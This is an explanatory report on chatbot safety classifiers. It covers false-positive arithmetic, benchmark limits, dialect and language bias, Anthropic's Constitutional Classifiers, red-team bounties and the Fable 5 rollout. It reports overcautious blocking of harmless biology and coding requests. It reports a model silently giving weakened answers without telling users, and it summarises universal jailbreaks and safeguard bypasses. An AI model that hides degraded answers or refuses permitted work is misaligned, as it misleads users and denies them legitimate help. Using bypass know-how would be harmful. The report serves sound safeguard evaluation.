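Most answers in a live product are acceptable, so even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose a chatbot writes 100,000 answers and 100 of them are harmful. A classifier with 90% recall catches 90 of the harmful ones. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags 999 of the 99,900 acceptable answers, so only 90 of its 1,089 flags (about 8%) are right. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, it would flag about 50 acceptable answers, and about 64% of its flags would be right.

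This difference does not show up on a test set where half the examples are harmful. The table compares how the classifier would do on such a test set and in the live product.

| False-positive rate | Precision, half harmful | F1, half harmful | Precision, live product | F1, live product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.9% | 0.94 | 8% | 0.15 |
| 0.05% | 99.9% | 0.95 | 64% | 0.75 |

The two versions look equally good on the test set, although one produces 20 times as many false alarms. An operator should therefore take recall and the false-positive rate from a test, not precision or F1, and calculate precision for its own traffic. Even then, the calculation works only if the acceptable answers in the test resemble those the product gives.

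Very low false-positive rates are also hard to measure. If a classifier flags none of n acceptable answers, the operator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 0.05%, the operator needs about 6,000 acceptable answers with no false alarms. The six English test sets that Lenin and colleagues used together contain only about 6,400 acceptable answers.

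A second check on flagged answers can raise precision. Suppose a slower classifier rechecks the 1,089 flagged answers, confirms 95% of the harmful ones and clears 95% of the acceptable ones. About 85 harmful and 50 acceptable answers remain flagged, so precision rises from 8% to 63%. The real gain is likely to be smaller, because different classifiers often misjudge the same answers.

### Scores on answers

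Four public test sets are common in evaluations of how well guards judge answers:

- WildGuardTest has 1,689 answers, 17% of them harmful. Some of the prompts are ordinary and others try to trick the model.
- BeaverTails has 3,021 answers to questions, with safety labels from people. 57% are harmful.
- SafeRLHF has 5,978 answers, also with labels from people. 55% are harmful.
- XSTest-Response has 446 answers, 17.5% of them harmful. Many of the prompts sound dangerous but are innocent.

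The table gives F1 on these sets for several recent guards. The scores for RealGuard and CoLaGuard, another guard that reasons without writing words, come from *RealGuard*. The rest come from Lenin and colleagues, who tested their own guard, HaloGuard 2.0, and took the other scores from earlier reports. The last row gives the calculated F1 for a hypothetical guard that flags every answer.

| Guard | WildGuardTest | BeaverTails | SafeRLHF | XSTest-Response |
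|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLaGuard, 8B | 0.808 | 0.866 | 0.712 | 0.926 |
| RealGuard, 8B | 0.775 | 0.874 | 0.725 | 0.936 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 0.807 | 0.838 | 0.638 | 0.938 |
| Shieldstral, 3B | 0.804 | 0.850 | 0.620 | 0.935 |
| Nemotron 3.5, 4B | 0.776 | 0.833 | 0.632 | 0.869 |
| HaloGuard 2.0, 0.8B | 0.719 | 0.830 | 0.817 | 0.854 |
| Flags every answer | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.30 |

The last row shows how much F1 depends on the share of harmful answers in the test set. A guard that flags every answer scores 0.71 on SafeRLHF, which is better than three of these guards and about level with CoLaGuard. Such a guard would be useless in practice, so F1 is a poor way to judge guards on a set with this many harmful answers. The comparison is approximate because *RealGuard* used only 2,000 SafeRLHF answers and the other reports may have used different samples.

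Guards seem to do poorly on SafeRLHF partly because its labels are strict. In *RealGuard*'s tests, the largest Qwen3Guard scored 0.634 on SafeRLHF when answers it labeled "controversial" counted as safe, and 0.709 when they counted as unsafe. Many of the answers that guards miss on SafeRLHF are probably borderline.

Separate error rates for acceptable and harmful answers are more useful than F1. HaloGuard 2.0 wrongly flags 5% of acceptable answers on WildGuardTest and misses 30% of harmful ones. On BeaverTails, it wrongly flags 18% and misses 19%. If the WildGuardTest rates held for the 100,000 answers above, the guard would catch 70 harmful answers and wrongly flag about 4,900 acceptable ones. About 1.4% of its flags would then be correct.

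False alarms would probably be much less common in ordinary use than in tests. Test sets contain many refusals and careful discussions of dangerous subjects, while much of a typical chatbot's output is about everyday tasks such as recipes and spreadsheets.

Recall also varies widely between guards. In *RealGuard*'s tests, RealGuard and the largest Qwen3Guard on its strict setting each caught about 83% of harmful answers on average, with test sets weighted by size. Llama Guard 4 caught 53%.

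### The Artificial Analysis comparison

Artificial Analysis, in partnership with NVIDIA, compared specialist guards, OpenAI's moderation service and two general-purpose models on 7,232 prompts. Of these, 1,699 came from WildGuardTest and 450 from XSTest. The other 5,083 came from ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a public chatbot, about 7% of which are toxic.

Artificial Analysis's comparison reports recall, the share of unsafe content that a guard catches, separately from specificity, the share of safe content that it allows. Some guards caught more unsafe prompts but also blocked more safe ones, while others did the reverse. A single F1 score would not show this difference. Artificial Analysis also timed each guard on 450 prompts, sent one at a time.

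However, the comparison doesn't measure how well guards judge answers, because Artificial Analysis left the answer blank, even for guards that normally receive one.

A guard that is good at classifying prompts can be bad at classifying answers. In tests by Zaratiana and colleagues, PolyGuard, a multilingual guard with 7 billion parameters, ranked first of seven guards on prompts, with an average F1 of 0.894, but sixth on answers, with 0.693. The best setting for a guard can also differ between prompts and answers. In *RealGuard*'s tests, the largest Qwen3Guard scored higher on prompts with its lenient setting (0.837, against 0.765 with the strict one) and higher on answers with its strict setting (0.813, against 0.791 with the lenient one).

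The delay figures have the same limitation. A product can often check a prompt while the main model is already working, which hides the delay. But to check an answer, it may have to hold text back from the user, and a test on prompts doesn't measure that wait. Timing one request at a time also gives little indication of how a guard performs with many users at once.

Different policy wording might also have changed the ranking. For guards that accept a policy, such as gpt-oss-safeguard and Granite Guardian, Artificial Analysis wrote one broad policy and used it for all three test sets. The policy for ShieldGemma covered more than the four categories that Google advertises. NVIDIA makes several of the guards in the comparison, although Artificial Analysis says it carried out the analysis independently.

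### What a benchmark score is worth

Test labels contain mistakes. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 cases in which an intermediate version of HaloGuard 2.0 disagreed with a benchmark label. They judged the label wrong in 19.4% of these cases and attributed 18.1% to a difference in policy, with some cases counted under more than one cause. The guard was wrong in the remaining cases.

They checked the labels against their own policy, which tends to favour their guard. Under that policy, for example, a rude answer is safe if it gives no dangerous help, while other policies forbid insults. Like Zaratiana and colleagues, they also reviewed only the cases where the guard and the label disagreed, so they would have missed any where both were wrong in the same way.

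Even rare label errors make a low false-positive rate impossible to measure. If 1% of the answers labelled acceptable are really harmful, a perfect classifier will appear to have a false-positive rate of 1%. That is 20 times the 0.05% in the example above, and the operator could not tell a perfect classifier from a mediocre one without rereading the answers.

A guard's training data can also resemble its test data. RealGuard's training set includes the training portions of WildGuard and BeaverTails, and its evaluation includes their test portions. Even if a dataset's two portions share no examples, they share a style and a set of labelling rules, so a high score partly measures how well the guard learned the dataset makers' idea of harm.

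The results are consistent with this. RealGuard scored 0.874 on BeaverTails but only 0.725 on SafeRLHF. The first version of HaloGuard 2.0, which was trained on generated answers, scored 0.723 on BeaverTails and 0.717 on SafeRLHF. The two guards differ in many other ways, so familiarity with BeaverTails may explain only part of RealGuard's advantage there.

HaloGuard 2.0's final scores have a different problem, because its developers wrote new training examples to correct its mistakes on the same test sets.

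A developer can also raise its scores by choosing a separate threshold for each test set. Lenin and colleagues found that this would have added about three points to their average F1. They used one rule for all their English tests, because a deployed guard isn't told which test set a request resembles. Zaratiana and colleagues also fixed their threshold, at 0.5. Reporting whichever of Qwen3Guard's two settings scores better on each test set has a similar effect to changing the threshold.

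Many leading guards are separated by less than three points. Lenin and colleagues rank HaloGuard 2.0 first on answers with an average of 83.63, ahead of two versions of Qwen3Guard with 83.57. That gap is too small to help a buyer choose between them. XSTest-Response contains only about 78 harmful answers, so missing one more lowers recall by 1.3 percentage points.

Benchmarks are still useful for ruling guards out. A guard that misses half of the harmful answers on several test sets is unlikely to do well on similar material. To choose between two guards whose scores differ by a point or two, an operator needs to test them on its own labelled answers.

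### Dialect and identity

An average error rate can hide a much higher rate for some groups. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The problem began with the annotators, who often rated harmless phrases in the dialect as toxic. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told it was probably in African American English.

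Words for identities and body parts cause similar errors. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of training-data filters and guard models, describes a blocklist that removes any text containing a listed sexual term, whatever the context. The audit cites earlier research showing that such lists suppress non-pornographic text by queer people and sex educators.

Language models can make the same mistake without a word list. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for automated moderators, includes a sentence by someone who found coming out to their parents hard but freeing. Nothing in it is harmful under any ordinary policy, but Llama 3.1 and Mistral flagged it, while Gemma 2 let it through. These were general-purpose models acting as moderators, and one sentence can't establish an error rate.

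A text's score sometimes changes when only the group it mentions changes. *When to Invoke* (2026), a paper on fairness in toxicity scoring, illustrates this with three texts that express the same sentiment about different groups and score 0.88, 0.69 and 0.78. At a threshold of 0.75, a system would flag the first and third texts but allow the second. At 0.8, it would flag only the first, so it would still treat the groups differently.

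Researchers have also measured dialect effects in reward models, which score answers during training. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) compared paired texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English. On average, the reward models agreed with human preferences about four percentage points less often for the African American Language texts. They also often scored the mainstream version higher and steered conversations towards mainstream English, even when the user had written in African American Language. Guards do a different job, so the figure may not apply to them.

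An output classifier can still be affected by a user's dialect, even though chatbots mostly write standard English, because many guards receive the user's message along with the answer. HaloGuard 2.0's first version often judged an answer mainly by the question. A guard that did this and was also biased against a dialect could block a harmless answer because of how the user writes. An operator can test for this by attaching the same harmless answer to two versions of a question, written in different dialects, and comparing the scores.

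The choice of guard also affects whose text gets flagged. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* ran three guards on 257,210 sentences that none of four training-data filters had flagged. Each guard labelled between 3,921 (1.5%) and 10,800 (4.2%) of them unsafe. Some of those flags were surely correct, so these percentages aren't error rates. About a third of Llama Guard's flags were for privacy, while 23% of Qwen3Guard's were for politically sensitive topics. Biographers therefore have more reason to worry about Llama Guard, while Qwen3Guard is the greater concern for campaigners who write about politics.

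### Does filtering silence the people it should protect?

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Johannes Welbl and colleagues found that reducing a language model's toxicity scores made it worse at handling text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects. Human raters also often disagreed with the high toxicity scores that remained after strong filtering.

This suggests that a filter can harm the groups it is supposed to protect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), a study of bias in language models, reports that African American Language makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major training datasets, and that filters remove it disproportionately. A model trained on such data learns little about the dialect, and an output classifier with the same bias could block some of the answers the model does get right, such as explaining a slur to someone who has just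 been called it.

The main objection to removing a classifier is that the groups whose text it wrongly flags are often also the targets of hateful text, so removing it would expose them to more abuse. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a review of automated moderation, describes research by Dutta that covered 1,266 identity groups and found systematic harm to marginalised groups in text written by language models.

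The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a better classifier can both miss less abuse and block less harmless text. They conflict only when the classifier is fixed, since the operator can then reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. An operator should therefore measure both error rates for each group. If it tracks only how much abuse gets through, the easiest way to improve that figure is to block everything that mentions the group.

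Several remedies address different causes. Sap and colleagues improve the labels by giving annotators information about dialect. This requires people to relabel the data and someone to identify the dialect correctly.

Training a classifier on pairs of harmful and harmless answers to the same questions can teach it not to react to a topic alone. After Lenin and colleagues added such pairs to HaloGuard 2.0's training data, its false-positive rate on XSTest-Response fell from 14% to 5%, and its miss rate fell from 14% to 6%. But its false-positive rate on NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 test set barely changed, from 27.7% to 27.0%. These results are for sensitive topics in general and don't show whether errors fell for any particular group.

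Other remedies don't change the classifier's weights, which suits operators that rent a model and can't retrain it. *When to Invoke* proposes FairToT, a system that checks for signs of unequal treatment at run time and uses additional prompts to reassess the toxicity score. *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025) uses a second model to score a language model's reasoning for fairness and gives the fairer reasoning more weight. This raised accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, but the second model's training data also came from BBQ. The paper also tests the method on content moderation, comparing mentions of Christians with mentions of Muslims. Both remedies add computation to each check that uses them, which matters in a live chat.

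A classifier could pass a fairness test that checks for equal scores across groups and still block harmless sentences about every group, if it gave them all the same high score.

### Languages other than English

PolyGuardPrompts is a test set of 1,709 conversations, each in 17 languages. Much of it is translated from English WildGuard data. The table compares F1 on answers in WildGuardTest with the average F1 on PolyGuardPrompts, using figures that Lenin and colleagues collected.

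| Guard | English, WildGuardTest | 17 languages, PolyGuardPrompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 0.789 | 0.776 |
| PolyGuard, 7B | 0.779 | 0.741 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 0.695 | 0.657 |
| WildGuard, 7B | 0.754 | 0.635 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 0.664 | 0.534 |

Qwen3Guard scores about one point lower across 17 languages than in English, and Llama Guard 4 scores 13 points lower. The test sets differ slightly and the 17 languages include English, so small gaps mean little, but the larger ones suggest that a guard's English score is a poor guide to how it will do in other languages.

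An average over 17 languages can hide further differences. Lenin and colleagues also trained a multilingual guard, HaloGuard 2.0-Poly, whose average F1 on PolyGuardPrompts was 0.831. The table gives its results for some languages and groups of languages.

| Language | False-positive rate | Miss rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.7% | 4.6% | 0.871 |
| Ten other European languages | 5.2% | 5.8% | 0.855 |
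| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 6.0% | 7.5% | 0.831 |
| Arabic | 6.2% | 7.4% | 0.827 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 12.0% | 0.739 |
| Hindi | 12.8% | 22.2% | 0.642 |

In Hindi, the guard misses harmful answers almost five times as often as in English and raises false alarms nearly three times as often. A different threshold can't fix this, because the guard is worse at telling harmful answers from harmless ones in Hindi. Some of the apparent errors may come from the translations, since a label given to an English answer can be wrong for a bad translation of it.

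Training on more languages can help. The first version of this guard was trained on about a million conversations in the same 17 languages and had an average F1 of 0.649. After corrective training, missed harmful answers fell from 1,531 to 360 and false alarms from 1,999 to 1,482. But the developers based the corrections on the guard's mistakes on PolyGuardPrompts, so these figures probably overstate the improvement on other text.

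Abdelnasser and colleagues show how badly a guard can do on text from a different source. They gave Arabic language models 8,270 harmful prompts, each in Modern Standard Arabic and five regional varieties, and had three guards judge the same answers. For two of the models, the table shows the share of answers each guard flagged.

| Guard | Karnak 1 | ALLaM 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, strict setting | 19.8% | 4.4% |
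| Llama Guard 4 | 8.8% | 1.5% |
| PolyGuard | 0.8% | 2.0% |

Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 4 both rated Karnak 1 as the more dangerous of the two models, while PolyGuard rated it as the safer one. When checked against human labels, PolyGuard caught only 6.7% of the unsafe answers. Its accuracy was just 1.4 percentage points higher than that of a guard that labeled every answer safe.

PolyGuard's training data included Arabic, and the classifier had a respectable average on PolyGuardPrompts. But its developers built the training data and that test from the same WildGuard material, largely by translation. The answers in the Arabic test came from Arabic language models responding to a different collection of prompts. HaloGuard 2.0-Poly was also trained on PolyGuard's training data, so its F1 of 0.827 in Arabic may not hold for answers like these either.

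Regional varieties of Arabic also affected the results, though not always in the same direction. Averaged across harm categories, Qwen3Guard's strict setting flagged 21.5% of Karnak 1's answers to prompts in Modern Standard Arabic and 25.4% of its answers to prompts in regional varieties. For ALLaM 2, the share fell from 7.4% to 6.6%, a change small enough to be due to chance. These figures combine changes in the models' answers with changes in the guard's accuracy. To separate the two, people would have to label answers in each variety, and an operator launching in a new region would need to do the same.

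## How well do they work against deliberate misuse?

A classifier that does well on ordinary traffic may still fail against an attacker who keeps rewording a request until something gets through. Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers to resist such attackers. They guard its Claude models against requests whose answers could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

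In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) worry more about a universal jailbreak than about a single leaked answer. A universal jailbreak is a prompting method that gets detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question in a field. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice who can't check the science needs reliable help with most of them. For example, they assume an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the process has ten steps, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of them is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This calculation treats the steps as independent and equally hard, and a real attacker could look some of them up elsewhere.

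### From a written list to a classifier

The "constitution" is a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The version for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page about the same research, contrasts recipes for mustard with recipes for mustard gas. The list includes permitted content to limit false alarms, since a classifier trained only on forbidden examples could learn to flag all of chemistry.

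The training examples come from the list:

1. A language model that has had no training to refuse writes questions in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to each.
2. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. Software translates and paraphrases the examples and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks. A language model also invents new attacks.
4. The developers add a pool of harmless questions and train the classifiers on the mixture.

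If a new danger appears, the developers can edit the list and generate new examples.

The first system had one classifier for prompts and a streaming classifier for answers. During training, every token in an answer carried the label of the whole answer, not its own label as in the open streaming classifiers described earlier. The answer classifier therefore learned to predict from the opening whether the complete answer would be harmful.

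An answer that has stopped can't resume, and the training score reflects this. By the end of training, the score at token t is the highest so far:

p(t) = max σ(z_s), over all tokens s up to t

Here z_s is the logit at token s. Because the loss uses the highest score so far, a mistakenly high score early in a harmless answer increases the loss at every later token. But only the highest-scoring token then affects the weight updates, which can make training unstable. Sharma and colleagues therefore start training with each token's own score and gradually shift to the maximum.

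### The first system's results

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions, and the figures people usually quote come from different ones.

Anthropic tested a prototype built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet by inviting 405 people to try to get answers to ten weapons questions, offering up to $15,000 for a successful method. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. One had seemed to succeed, but only because a software fault kept sending text, up to 128 tokens, after the classifier had flagged the answer.

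The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, too many for a usable product. For the later version, the developers used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and greatly expanded the list of permitted content. They tested it on 10,000 machine-generated attacks about chemical weapons, which succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance.

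The 0.38% also applies only to a narrow list. When Sharma and colleagues used the same improved method to cover the full range of weapons, it refused about 1.74% of traffic. Even the narrow version refused noticeably more questions about chemistry, so it would have refused chemists more often than the average user.

In February 2025, Anthropic let the public try for a week to get a version of Claude guarded by classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, and Anthropic judged one of their methods universal, meaning that it worked on every question. The demo was easier to beat than a live product would be, because an automatic grader told participants when an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic left the classifiers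 unchanged all week.

### Reading the question and the answer together

The 2025 answer classifier checked answers without the prompt, which makes some answers impossible to judge. For example, "Yes, but use twice as much" could be about flour or a poison. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair of classifiers with one "exchange classifier". It checks the prompt, then checks the answer alongside the prompt, in batches of tokens as the model writes it. The existing prompt classifier could do this without special training.

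The team compared the two designs by paying people to attack them. They counted a serious failure when a single attack method got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The older design had 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries, and the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000, a little under half the rate.

Two failures is a small number, though. If both designs were equally weak and every query were an independent trial, the exchange classifier would do at least this well about a quarter of the time. The two designs also guarded different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this matters much. The hours attackers reported also suggest that the exchange classifier is harder to defeat. Four methods got answers to all eight questions despite the older design, after an average of 27 hours'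 work. One method did so against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

The exchange classifier increased compute use by 50% because it checks answers with a larger model than the older design did.

### A cheap first stage

To reduce the computation required, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes the doubtful ones to a larger, more accurate classifier, which makes the decision. The small classifier's threshold can be low because its false alarms use some extra computation but don't block anyone. It also has to be low, because any attack the small classifier misses never reaches the larger one.

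In their cascade, the small classifier was about a third of the size of the large one and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. A threefold saving came from replacing the large classifier with a newer, more efficient one, and the remaining factor of 1.8 came from the cascade design. The small classifier accounted for 77% of the cascade's compute because it processed all traffic. Attackers found 5 serious failures in 569,000 queries, almost exactly the exchange classifier's rate.

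OpenAI also uses a cascade for biology. The system card for GPT-5, the safety document OpenAI published with that model, describes the first tier as "a fast, topical classifier model", as quoted by Cunningham and colleagues. This tier determines whether the content is about biology, and if it is, a second check that uses more compute runs. Anthropic's first stage instead checks for attempts to get past the safeguards. A topic filter has an easier task because it doesn't need to recognise bad intent, but it must send every student's question about cell division to the second tier.

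### A probe on the model's own activations

A linear probe reuses the main model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute for each token. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

z_t = w·ψ_t + b

p_t = σ(z_t)

Here ψ_t is the list of activations at token t, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is the sigmoid function used earlier. Cunningham and colleagues join the activations from all layers into one list, which worked better than using only a few layers.

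The probe adds very little compute because it reuses activations the main model has already computed. For a medium-sized open model, it needs an estimated 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. However, the probe's weights are fitted to one model's activations, so developers will probably need to train a new probe for each main model. Companies that rent a model through an API usually can't build one.

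To keep a single odd token from stopping a harmless answer, Cunningham and colleagues average the logits of the latest M tokens during training:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−M+1)) / M

They found that M = 16 worked best. Suppose 15 of the last 16 tokens have a logit of −3 and one has a logit of 8 (invented figures). The one high token alone would give a probability above 0.999 and stop the answer, but the average logit is −2.3, which gives a probability of 0.09. If all 16 tokens had a logit of 3, the probability would be 0.95. Averaging delays detection slightly, because the average takes several tokens to rise when an answer turns harmful. In live use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

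Averaging doesn't solve the labelling problem described earlier, that a harmful answer may open with harmless text. If a harmful and a harmless answer share an opening, ordinary training would push the probe's score for it towards 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the penalty at each token by

w_t = exp(z̄_t) / Σ exp(z̄_s)

where the sum runs over all the scored tokens in the exchange. Tokens with low scores then hardly count, so the probe can score the opening as harmless without a penalty, even if the answer later turns bad. In a harmless exchange, any high score gets most of the weight and a heavy penalty. This suits a system in which one flag ends the answer.

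When the probe used all layers, it missed roughly 1.4% of attacks in a test on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. It did nearly as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

Combining the probe with a separate classifier worked better than using either one alone. Their scores on attacks were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, which suggests that the probe picks up signals the classifier misses.

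### The final system

The production system puts the probe first. It monitors every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the system combines both logits:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe's logit is 2 and the classifier's is −4, the combined logit is −0.7. The probability falls from 0.88 with the probe alone to 0.33, so a low classifier score can outweigh a moderately high probe score.

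The table compares the four designs. Cost is relative to the 2025 design, which Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt for these tests.

| Design | Serious failures | Attack queries | Relative cost | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
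| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The last row includes an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. Testers found one serious failure, after 30 hours, but no method that worked on all eight questions. The 0.05% figure comes from a month in which the system scored real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without blocking any of it.

The final system uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier and 29 times less than the rebuilt 2025 design. Cunningham and colleagues compare its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. That comparison overstates the new architecture's advantage, because the rebuilt 2025 design refused only 0.073% of traffic. The final system refuses slightly more traffic than the two designs before it.

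A rate of 0.05% means that one query in 2,000 is flagged, which few users would notice. This rate includes real attacks, so it isn't the false-positive rate. If attacks are much rarer than that, most flags will be mistakes, as in the earlier calculation on rare harms.

Pooling the three newer designs strengthens the evidence for reading the question and answer together. Combined, they had 8 serious failures in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the older design, and every query were an independent trial, a result this good would occur about one time in twenty. But one person's queries build on one another, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. The counts are too small to rank the three newer designs.

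Anthropic has kept the arrangement for later models. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a probe in Claude Opus 5 that reads the activations on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second stage.

### Tests from outside

Anthropic designed and ran all of these tests. The best outside evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that attacks companies' safeguards with their cooperation. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that its experts found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested by late 2025.

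However, getting past safeguards now takes more effort. AISI compared two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the earlier model's safeguards and more than 7 hours to get past the later model's, and AISI expects a novice to take far longer. AISI lists Constitutional Classifiers among the layers of defence behind recent progress, but it doesn't name the two models or isolate the effect of classifiers.

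Seven hours is far less than the thousands logged in Anthropic's bounty programmes. The systems and questions differ, so the comparison isn't direct, but it suggests that the testers' skill matters more than their total hours. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for their two-classifier cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

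The progress is also uneven. AISI found that systems were much better defended against biological misuse than against misuse in most other subjects, and basic, widely available methods still defeated some recent systems. More capable models were hardly more robust, and AISI attributes differences in robustness mostly to how much work the company had done on its defences. Classifiers offer little protection for models whose weights anyone can download, because the user can run the model without them.

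### Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. Flagged requests went to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and users received a notice. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a model this capable.

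Anthropic reported that an outside bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. AISI made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them take enough time and effort that they can be detected before anyone uses them widely.

The classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and many of these interventions blocked harmless requests by design. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests next to the dangerous ones, so an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only harmless material. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

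Correcting one kind of error can increase the other, as happened with Fable 5. Amazon researchers bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. The US government then imposed export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality. According to Anthropic, several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

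Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a retrained classifier that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time. Anthropic acknowledged that this classifier also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. *False Positives*, published by it-daily, quotes a Reddit user who complained that the new safeguards "trigger on far too many tasks".

Anthropic says that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. Later, in September, AISI did not get to test Anthropic's latest model before release, when its findings could still have changed the safeguards, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

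### The complaints in June

Scientists complained about the biology classifier almost immediately. A June news report, *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, quotes Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, who wrote that Fable 5 flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. Other users reported trouble with a security architect's CV and with software for managing a laboratory. Silicon Canals reports that an Anthropic spokesperson conceded the safeguards were too strict and promised fewer false alarms in biology.

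These are individual complaints, so they don't give an error rate. But Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) confirms that the company intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Much of the blocking the scientists ran into was therefore intended. Anthropic argues that it would otherwise have had to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months, and that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. This is a reasonable argument for a temporary restriction, but it does little to help an immunologist who needs the model now.

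AI researchers objected instead to how Fable 5 handled some requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. When it detected these requests, it gave a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user, rather than passing them to Opus. Fortune (2026) traced the backlash to one paragraph in a 319-page system card. The blogger and developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the passage, in which Anthropic estimates that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

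This safeguard would have affected few users, but they could not tell whether it had affected them. A user who doesn't know that an answer had been weakened may rely on it, whereas a visible refusal lets them appeal or try another model. Anthropic apologised in a statement to *WIRED*, which Willison reproduced, and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff". It switched to visible fallbacks for these requests.

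### What Anthropic changed

In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology constitution, with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Most questions about lab results, symptoms and coursework should now get through. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger fallbacks, which go to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

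Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity with Fable 5.1, released in September. Part of the drop came from a rule change that lets users look for software vulnerabilities, though they still may not develop ways to exploit them. The August figure also combines the effects of looser rules and a retrained classifier. Neither figure measures how much better the classifiers became at applying the same policy, and Anthropic gives no matching figure for harmful requests that now get through.

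Retraining can't fully solve the problem for professional researchers. A vaccine developer and a would-be attacker may need the same information about a virus, and the attacker can claim to be a vaccine developer. Anthropic therefore vets researchers through its Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved scientists access to models with looser biology safeguards. It has set up a similar programme for Fable 5.1 in partnership with the US government.

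People with no harmful intent can still trigger the classifiers by accident. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can cause a block. Anthropic also charges for some blocked requests, even when the model has written nothing, to discourage coordinated attacks. It does this for biology, copying and frontier AI development, where it says its false-positive rates are lowest. A biologist can therefore be charged for a harmless question that the classifier blocks by mistake.

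## Can a classifier tell when an answer is unsupported or false?

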